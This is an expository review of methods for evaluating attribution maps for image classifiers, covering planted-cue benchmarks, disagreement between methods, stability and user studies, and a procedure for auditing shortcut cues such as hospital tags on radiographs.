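Measuring the rise in entropy avoids giving a high score to a method that returns noise for every network, because its entropy would be high both times. A rise shows that the map depends on learned weights, but not that the map is faithful, because a map can become more orderly through training and still highlight the wrong things.

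Researchers sometimes draw stronger conclusions than the test allows. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the original weight test to a new transformer and found low similarity between the maps from before and after the weights were randomised. It took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but maps of unrelated noise would also have had low similarity.

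### Making sure the network uses a planted cue

Researchers can check an attribution map against a cue they planted in the images, but only if the network uses that cue. Yang and Kim (2019) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, BAM, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects into scenes and trained pairs of networks for which they knew whether a given object mattered more to one than to the other. They then compared attributions between networks and between images, and found that some widely used methods were more likely than others to assign importance to features that mattered little.

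In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) question whether earlier benchmarks had established which evidence their networks used. Even if the background predicts the label perfectly, a network can still use the object in front. In a dataset of dogs and birds from a 2020 benchmark, where the background always matched the label, they found that one network could classify the images accurately from the background alone, the animal alone or both, so a map that highlighted the animal would not necessarily be wrong. For BAM, they note that the evidence for what the networks ignored came from out-of-distribution images. Cutting out an object also leaves a hole in its shape, so the background can still reveal what the object was.

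CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, consists of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Each question determines which objects are relevant. A correct answer suggests that the network used those objects, although it could sometimes guess correctly from other clues.

Zhou and colleagues made their planted cue necessary by spoiling the labels. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A classifier that ignores the planted cue then has an expected accuracy of at most

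max(r, 1 − r).

At r = 0.5, the original photograph contains no information about the new label. Every image with the new label "positive" then receives an artefact. A network that classifies nearly all new images correctly must be using the artefact. With 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95% accuracy by luck is less than one in 10⁴³.

### Watermarks, blur and other artefacts

Zhou and colleagues applied this procedure to photographs of similar bird species. They used five artefacts that could plausibly enter a dataset by accident: a blurred outer area, a dimmed centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, and a watermark with "IMG" and four digits. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with r = 0.5 and examined the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy.

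For each map, they calculated the share of attribution inside the region F where the artefact can appear,

share = Σ |aᵢ| for i in F / Σ |aᵢ| for all i.

This should be close to 1, because nothing outside F can explain the high accuracy. The region is the same for images without the artefact, since a network can use the artefact's absence as evidence for the negative class.

None of the five methods tested, including LIME and SHAP, consistently placed nearly all of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, with an average share of 0.69 in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 0.40 for a random map. On average, a pixel in the right region therefore received about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel elsewhere, but nearly a third of the total went to pixels that could not help the network.

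Zhou and colleagues used GradientSHAP as their version of SHAP, so their results don't settle how well KernelSHAP would do. They didn't test ordinary integrated gradients. Their measure also adds up absolute values, so scattered positive and negative attributions outside the region reduce the share inside it, even when they cancel and add nothing to the total class score.

SHAP was most dependable for watermarks. The share it gave the watermark rose as a network became more accurate during training, as it should when the network relies more on it. The other combinations of method and artefact showed weak or erratic trends. SHAP also gave larger watermarks a higher share. Auditors would want the reverse, since they are more likely to need help with small watermarks than with obvious ones.

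In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised r from 0.5 to 1 so that the birds became useful again. For a nearly perfect classifier, they calculate that the artefact's share of the Shapley value should be at least 1.5 − r, a minimum that falls from 1 to 0.5 as r rises. SHAP's attributions followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other artefacts. They find this worrying because SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values. However, their calculation divides the classifier's accuracy between the artefact and the rest of the image, while SHAP divides the class score of one photograph. The mismatch is therefore a reason for concern but doesn't show that SHAP violates its own axioms.

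### Evidence that something is absent

The maps often showed the watermark's role more clearly when it was present than when its absence determined the label. Zhou and colleagues suggest that LIME can hide a visible watermark but can't easily add a missing one.

Suppose a network gives the class "no watermark" a score of 1 if a certain corner of the image has no watermark and 0 otherwise. When LIME paints over that corner in a photograph without a watermark, the score stays at 1, so the corner gets a weight of 0 even though the score depends only on it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same problem, because the black image also scores 1 and there is no difference in score to divide among the pixels.

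GradientSHAP can do better if its baselines are real photographs. If half of them have a watermark, the average baseline score is 0.5, and GradientSHAP attributes the remaining 0.5 to the corner. Zhou and colleagues used the whole test set as baselines, including the watermarked images. A user who doesn't suspect a watermark may choose baselines without any, and then even GradientSHAP attributes nothing to the corner.

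### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The software can redraw a bird without one of these parts, such as the beak, instead of covering the part with a grey patch.

Hesse and colleagues also removed parts from half of the training images, so that a bird without a beak was not out-of-distribution for the networks. Such a bird may fit several species, so the training labels included all of them. The researchers could then remove a part and measure the effect on a network's logit without the distortion usual in deletion tests.

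To test a map, they added up the attribution in each part of the bird and marked the parts above a threshold, chosen to balance missing important parts against marking unimportant ones. They then redrew the bird with only the marked parts, which should preserve the prediction, and without them, which should change it. They also checked how many unimportant parts and background objects the map left unmarked. All scores run from 0 to 1.

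| Test | Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays with only marked parts | Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| | LIME | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Prediction changes without marked parts | Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| | LIME | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Unimportant items left unmarked | Integrated gradients | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| | LIME | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

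LIME and integrated gradients both found most of the parts that mattered, though LIME marked somewhat more unimportant items on all three networks. On two tests of finding the parts that decided the vision transformer's prediction, LIME scored higher than integrated gradients by 0.10 and 0.11. But when Hesse and colleagues trained a second transformer, integrated gradients' scores on the same tests changed by 0.11 and 0.10. Results from one transformer are therefore not enough to show that LIME suits transformers better.

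Integrated gradients was much worse at ordering the parts by importance. Hesse and colleagues removed one part of each bird at a time and compared the drop in the logit with that part's attribution. The average rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, were 0.34 for VGG16, 0.18 for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for the transformer. Grad-CAM had 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, so the weakness was not specific to integrated gradients.

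Dividing a joint effect among parts can preserve their order, as in the four-region example, where all three methods rank the regions in the same order as the effects of hiding each one alone. But when two parts provide the same evidence, removing only one may have almost no effect, even though both can receive credit. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats the parts as independent, which they may not be in a real network. The low correlations are still a good reason not to interpret attributions as the effects of removing individual parts.

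The same paper gives LIME zeros for this test because the researchers treated its output as a list of marked and unmarked pixels, from which they couldn't calculate an order. LIME does give every superpixel a weight, but the usual picture leaves the weights out. LIME's average score of about 0.3 in the paper includes these zeros, so it shouldn't be used to compare LIME with integrated gradients.

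### Why the signs matter

The FunnyBirds experiments also tested whether a map is specific to a class. For each bird, Hesse and colleagues chose two other species that each shared a different pair of parts with it. The map for each species should give more weight to the pair that species shares with the bird. Random maps would be right half the time.

| | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
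| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Ignoring the signs made the maps less specific on every network, though slightly better at finding important parts. This supports Sundararajan and Taly's reply to the weight test. The signs carry much of the class-specific information in integrated gradients, while the absolute values are more likely to preserve the general outline of the picture.

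### Cues that suit each method

Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and GradientSHAP, while Hesse and colleagues tested LIME and integrated gradients, so their results are only partly comparable. Still, the type of cue explains many of the methods' successes and failures.

| Method | Finds best | Likely to miss or misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | separate parts that fit its superpixels | absent marks, faint cues, blur or dimming |
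| GradientSHAP | clearly visible watermarks | less visible marks, artefacts of colour or texture |
| Integrated gradients | separate parts, and parts specific to a class | the relative importance of parts, evidence that matches the baseline |

LIME probably struggles with blur and dimming because Zhou and colleagues used the package's default fill, which paints each hidden patch in its mean colour. A blurred patch painted in one colour still lacks detail, and a dimmed patch stays dim, so hiding the patch leaves the evidence in place if the network relies on either property. Painting over a watermark or a stripe of random pixels does remove the cue. LIME had the same weakness with the sepia photographs, where the artefact covered the whole image.

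A faint cue is also harder to isolate with LIME because the segmentation algorithm may not separate it from its surroundings. LIME can then highlight a large patch of background without distinguishing the small watermark inside it, as with the 10 by 10 pixel marker in the medical example.

KernelSHAP is not in the table because neither study tested it. With LIME's superpixels and fill, it would have the same problems with blur and faint marks, because the Shapley kernel doesn't change what the altered images contain.

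### Newer benchmarks

The FunnyBirds results come from networks trained on invented birds in 2023. They remain relevant to ViT-B/16 because that architecture is still in use in 2026, but they don't establish how the methods perform on newer networks or other training data. More recently, Schinagl and colleagues planted a cue by adding a white circle to photographs of sunglasses, but they used it to examine their own learned explainer.

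*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tests 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including vision transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and outlines of the objects in them. It processes every map in the same way before scoring it, which makes comparisons between convolutional networks and transformers fairer. An outline shows where an object is but not which pixels a network uses, so the benchmark complements tests with planted cues but doesn't replace them.

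### Are planted cues too simple?

The main objection to these tests is that planted cues don't resemble the evidence in ordinary photographs. A network trained on natural images may combine fur, ears, snow and an animal's pose, and some of these cues can substitute for others. An attribution method that finds a watermark when it is the only cue the network can use could still fail on such a mixture.

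Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their birds don't fully represent natural images. When they tried real backgrounds and textured parts, the results hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore these distractions. This makes the simple drawings more reasonable, but the added details were irrelevant to the species, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a background is partly useful.

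*AttributionLab* (2023), which uses a fully synthetic setting, acknowledges that such tests may look primitive but defends them as a controlled laboratory where researchers can examine a method before using it elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues similarly compare their tests to the unit tests that programmers run on small pieces of software, which can reveal faults but can't prove that a program works.

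This reply is convincing when the planted cue is easier than the natural one in every respect, but less so for a blurred border, which may be easy for a network to use but hard to show on a heat map. If a method fails on blur, that is strong evidence against using it to look for blur, but weaker evidence that it would miss a chest tube, which is compact and has clear edges.

A method's settings also affect its results. If LIME misses a blurred region because of its mean-colour fill, a different fill may help. Users can check this by testing both fills on the same network, since with a planted cue the right answer is the same for both.

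Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any audit, developers train a network that has to use a known artefact and then apply their usual attribution method to it. An auditor of a medical classifier could plant a small marker, a faint change in brightness and a missing label in separate trials. If the attribution maps show only the marker, the auditor knows to look for the other two by changing the images directly.

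## What people can learn from the maps

A developer who plants a cue knows what a faithful map should highlight, but someone auditing an ordinary classifier doesn't, and often has several maps of the same photograph that don't match.

### Conflicting maps

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

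Nearly all of them ignored differences in the size of the attributions, because they considered numbers from different methods incomparable. They looked at whether the methods put the same features on top, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. For two explanations A and B, feature agreement is

|top k features of A ∩ top k features of B| / k,

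and stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both. By these criteria, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients agree on the toy classifier, although none of their attributions for region b equals the effect of hiding it.

Krishna and colleagues measured how closely attribution methods agreed on 1,449 photographs classified by a ResNet-18. LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same regions, taken from a dataset with outlined objects. On average, they shared 95% of their top regions, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

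This contrast has several likely causes. LIME and KernelSHAP hide the same regions and differ mainly in how they weight the altered images, and a photograph with few outlined objects has few regions to rank. SmoothGrad measures sensitivity, while integrated gradients measures contributions relative to a baseline. A rank correlation over all pixels also gives each of the thousands of nearly blank pixels as much weight as a bright one. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that either map is wrong, but a reader can't tell from two similar-looking heat maps that they measure different things.

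*A comparative analysis of explainable AI (XAI) techniques* (Chakraborty, Dipto and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and two other methods on a dataset of 7,390 pet photographs. The methods tended to pick out intuitive features such as outlines, faces and eyes, but they agreed only slightly on which features were critical.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations to find out how people choose between them. The explanations were for a network that predicted a defendant's risk score for reoffending from seven facts about the defendant, so the study involved no images. About a third of the reasons people gave were about a method's theory or publication date, and another third were about how well an explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal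 rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

The sample is small, but the reliance on intuition is worrying because it favours plausible maps over faithful ones.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. More agreement could spare users some confusion. But if developers train a model to make two methods agree, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that either method is right.

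### Small changes to the photograph

A single method can also produce quite different maps of two nearly identical photographs. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) tested integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME on four networks and about 70,000 images. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it sideways by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise or compressed it, then compared the maps from before and after.

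A pair of images counted only if the network's top class stayed the same. Otherwise, the comparison could mix maps for two different outputs. If a rotation changes the prediction from "wolf" to "husky", for example, the two maps should differ because they explain different classes.

The score can change even when the top class stays the same. If region a of the toy classifier fades to half strength, the score drops from 0.90 to 0.35 and region b's Shapley value drops from 0.20 to 0.05. A faithful map has to reflect these changes, even if the top class stays the same. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that a stricter rule could also exclude pairs with a large change in confidence.

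The table gives their averages for ImageNet. The paper rescales rank correlations so that 0.5 means unrelated rankings, but the table uses the usual scale from −1 to 1. The last column, calculated from the paper's overlap scores, shows roughly how many of the 100 highest values are in the same place in both maps.

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Shared among top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
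| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 11 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 7 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 13 |

Apart from Grad-CAM, the methods kept little of their original ranking of pixels. Most of the brightest few pixels in an integrated gradients map would no longer be among the brightest after a change that left the predicted class the same.

Some of this instability may come from the comparison itself. When a photograph is rotated, the animal moves, and a faithful map should move with it. The paper notes that rotation and shifting break the alignment between the two maps but describes no step to realign them, so a map that followed the animal perfectly would still score lower. Grad-CAM is affected less because it starts from a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells. LIME has a further disadvantage because all pixels in a superpixel have the same value, so the choice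 of the top 100 among them is arbitrary.

The paper's figures also contradict one another. It reports that ImageNet images kept their predicted class 63.3% of the time, averaged over networks and alterations, but the highest rates it lists for the five alterations (88.1%, 0.6%, 9.0%, 94.4% and 11.7%) average only 41%. It also reports that a 20-pixel shift almost always changed the prediction, which is surprising for networks trained on ImageNet. Grad-CAM's advantage appeared with every network and dataset, but the exact scores need an independent check.

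Even a reliable stability score would not establish faithfulness. A program that highlights the centre of every photograph would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the classifier. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also note that a method can be stable while consistently highlighting irrelevant features. A faithful map can also be unstable, because if a network switches between cues when the image changes slightly, its map should change too.

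### Predicting what a classifier will do

If maps help people understand a classifier, people who have studied them should be better at predicting its output on new images. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. After screening, about 240 people remained per task, around 30 in each of eight conditions.

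In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most conditions, attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without maps. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps of visually striking areas, made without using the classifier. This second group shows whether any heat map would help simply by making people pay more attention.

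The first task used a wolf and husky classifier that relied on the background, like the one in the LIME paper. The second used leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confused. In the first and third tasks, half of the predictions shown were wrong, so recognizing the animal was not enough to predict the classifier's output.

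Colin and colleagues define utility as the accuracy of people trained with maps divided by the accuracy of people trained without them. The table shows the accuracies themselves, averaged over the three rounds.

| Maps shown during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| striking areas, classifier ignored | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
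| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Integrated gradients raised accuracy by about 10 points for wolves and huskies and 8 points for leaves, but only the gain for leaves was statistically significant. With about 30 people per group, the test could easily miss a real benefit of this size. No method helped with the foxes.

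These results are better evidence than the husky experiment in the LIME paper, because a different group of people saw each kind of map and had to predict the classifier's output instead of saying whether they trusted it. They confirm that maps can help people learn a classifier's rule, but the participants were not experts and studied only 15 images each. The study didn't include LIME or SHAP. The closest method in the table is occlusion, which also hides parts of the image.

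Colin and colleagues then examined why maps failed on the foxes. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful, and may even have been slightly less useful. The complexity of the maps didn't explain the failure either. The best predictor of failure was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Highlighting an ear doesn't help much if both foxes have ears and the classifier relies on a subtle difference in their shape. This fits the objection that maps show which regions a classifier uses but not what it uses in them. But the study had only three tasks, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

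### Finding a faulty model

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked whether people can use maps to reject a bad classifier. They first checked that the maps contained the information needed to do this. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo forest. The network classified pictures of sky and bamboo alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

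The maps highlighted the planted cue. Compared with a reference map that put all the attribution on the background, integrated gradients scored 0.70, LIME 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical maps. With a second reference that also followed the pattern within the background, the scores were 0.85, 0.88 and 0.78.

In a separate experiment, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with each classifier's predictions and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for sale on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the median ratings.

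| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound classifier | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Classifier that relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Classifier trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, the median was the same for the sound classifier and the classifier that relied on backgrounds. Most people noticed that the second classifier's maps did not highlight what they expected, but they didn't firmly reject it. They did reject the classifier trained with wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

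Those testers could see the background in every photograph, but a cue is harder to detect when nobody has thought of it and it may be missing from the images under review. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and trained others that did not rely on these cues for comparison.

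They compared the maps in three ways. On images that contained the cue, they checked whether a faulty network's map highlighted it. On images without the cue, they checked whether the faulty network's maps looked different from a sound network's. They also gave the sound network images with the cue, to see whether its maps wrongly suggested that it relied on the cue.

The methods tested included integrated gradients but not LIME or SHAP. They could reveal a visible tag or stripes to someone who already suspected them, but did worse on blur. On images without the cue, they could not reliably distinguish a faulty network from a sound one. They also sometimes highlighted the cue when the network did not use it, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the network relies on a shortcut.

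The failure on images without the cue is partly unavoidable. If a network predicts "arthritis" whenever an image contains a hospital tag, a map of an image with no tag cannot highlight the tag. An auditor who checks 50 such images may find every map reasonable. The paper therefore advises users to make maps of images that contain the suspected cue, for the class the cue predicts.

In a user study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and didn't tell the rest. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the faulty models, and SmoothGrad didn't help the informed group either. The only explanation that helped the informed group was a method that tests for concepts named in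 advance, and it helped only with visible cues. The study is indirect evidence about LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients because it didn't test them.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this failure is. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the spurious feature is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective. The disagreement is about whether explanations contain enough information to detect the fault. The user study tested whether people detected it, which also requires them to notice the information and interpret it correctly.

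### Preferred maps and recognisable objects

People may like a map or recognise the object in it without learning anything about the classifier. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP with Grad-CAM, ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP in a study with 43 participants. The participants first saw a heat map and only the part of the photograph it ranked highest, and chose the object from four classes or answered "not sure". They then saw the whole photograph with its correct label and picked the clearest and most accurate of the four maps.

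| | Correct guesses | Share of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |

Participants guessed correctly 81.6% of the time with PartitionSHAP maps. They guessed most accurately with Grad-CAM but preferred MorphoSHAP four times as often, so the guessing and preference tasks measure different things.

Neither task required participants to predict the classifier's behaviour. Maps do well on the guessing task if they show a recognisable part of the object, so a careful hand-drawn outline would probably do very well. A faithful map of the wolf classifier would do badly, because someone who saw only a patch of snow would have no reason to guess "wolf". In the preference task, participants had to judge which map was accurate without having seen any evidence of which pixels the classifier used. The study therefore supports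 the claim that people find MorphoSHAP's maps clear, but not that the maps help them understand the model.

### Overlap with radiologists' marks

In medicine, researchers often compare maps with areas that experts have marked. Saporta, Gui and colleagues did this for ten findings on chest radiographs in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). According to Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, Grad-CAM located the findings significantly less well than a benchmark set by radiologists, and did even worse on small or complex abnormalities. They also cite a 2021 study by Arun and colleagues in which several gradient-based methods located disease no better than chance and produced substantially different maps when the network was retrained.

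These are good reasons not to use such a map to locate disease, but they don't establish that the maps are unfaithful, because the network may not use the same evidence as a radiologist. If the network detects a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it, a faithful map highlights the tube instead of the area the radiologist marked. A map that highlighted the lung would score better but would hide the network's reliance on the tube. Colin and colleagues object to this kind of test because it assumes that classifiers rely on the features people use.

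Low overlap between a map and an abnormality can mean that the map is unfaithful, that the network relies on something else, or that the map is too coarse to outline a small abnormality. High overlap is also ambiguous, because an edge detector could achieve it if the abnormality has a clear outline. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change the image and see how the network responds.

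### Shortcuts found with the help of maps

Researchers have used maps in this way to find shortcuts that nobody had planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. Their heat maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted a source tag in the corner of many horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and it predicted "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car.

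DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks that detected COVID-19 on chest radiographs. The networks were accurate on images from the same sources as their training data but much less so on images from elsewhere. Attribution maps highlighted text markers and other areas outside the lungs. The researchers then altered radiographs and found that such features affected the predictions.

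In both cases, the maps drew attention to a specific cue that people might otherwise have overlooked. This is a success for attribution, although Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different method from the three discussed here. The evidence that the classifiers relied on these cues came from the altered images.

### From a map to a measured effect

Anyone who can run a classifier on edited images can follow the same procedure. Suppose an auditor is examining a network that detects arthritis on knee X-rays.

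1. The auditor makes maps for many radiographs, including training images that the network labels "arthritis", and notices that several highlight a hospital tag.
2. The auditor turns this into a hypothesis that could be wrong, namely that adding the tag makes the network predict arthritis.
3. The auditor pastes the tag onto new radiographs that lack it, and removes it from others that have it.
4. The network classifies each radiograph before and after the edit, and the auditor records the change in its score and prediction.
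5. The auditor repeats the test with a harmless edit of the same size in the same place, such as a blank rectangle.

For the fourth step, Adebayo and colleagues defined a spurious score in their 2022 paper. It covers images that lack the cue and that the network does not assign to class j:

spurious score = P(network predicts j after the cue is added).

They call a network faulty if its score is above 0.85 for any of their cues and sound if its score is below 0.10 for all cues and classes. Networks in between count as neither.

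For instance, if the tag changes the prediction to "arthritis" for 180 of 200 radiographs, the spurious score is 0.90, with a standard error of about 0.02. If the blank rectangle changes only 10 predictions, the auditor has strong evidence that the network responds to the tag itself. If the rectangle changes 170, the network might be reacting to any unusual patch in that corner.

The spurious score counts only changed predictions, so it can miss a cue with a smaller influence. In a two-class network, a tag that raised the probability of arthritis from 0.10 to 0.40 on every radiograph would have a spurious score of zero. Also reporting the average change in the class score avoids this problem.

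The third step includes both adding and removing a cue because the two tests can give different answers. Like region b of the toy classifier, a tag could affect the prediction only in combination with other evidence, such as a visible sign of arthritis. Testing the tag only on healthy knees would then miss the shortcut.

Editing images can test cues that maps display badly. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on blur can blur or sharpen the background and measure the effect, even if no map highlighted it. But the auditor has to suspect blur first, and a negative result for the tag doesn't rule out reliance on blur. Tests on images from other hospitals can reveal a problem before anyone suspects a particular cue, as with the COVID-19 networks, although a drop in accuracy doesn't identify which cue caused it.
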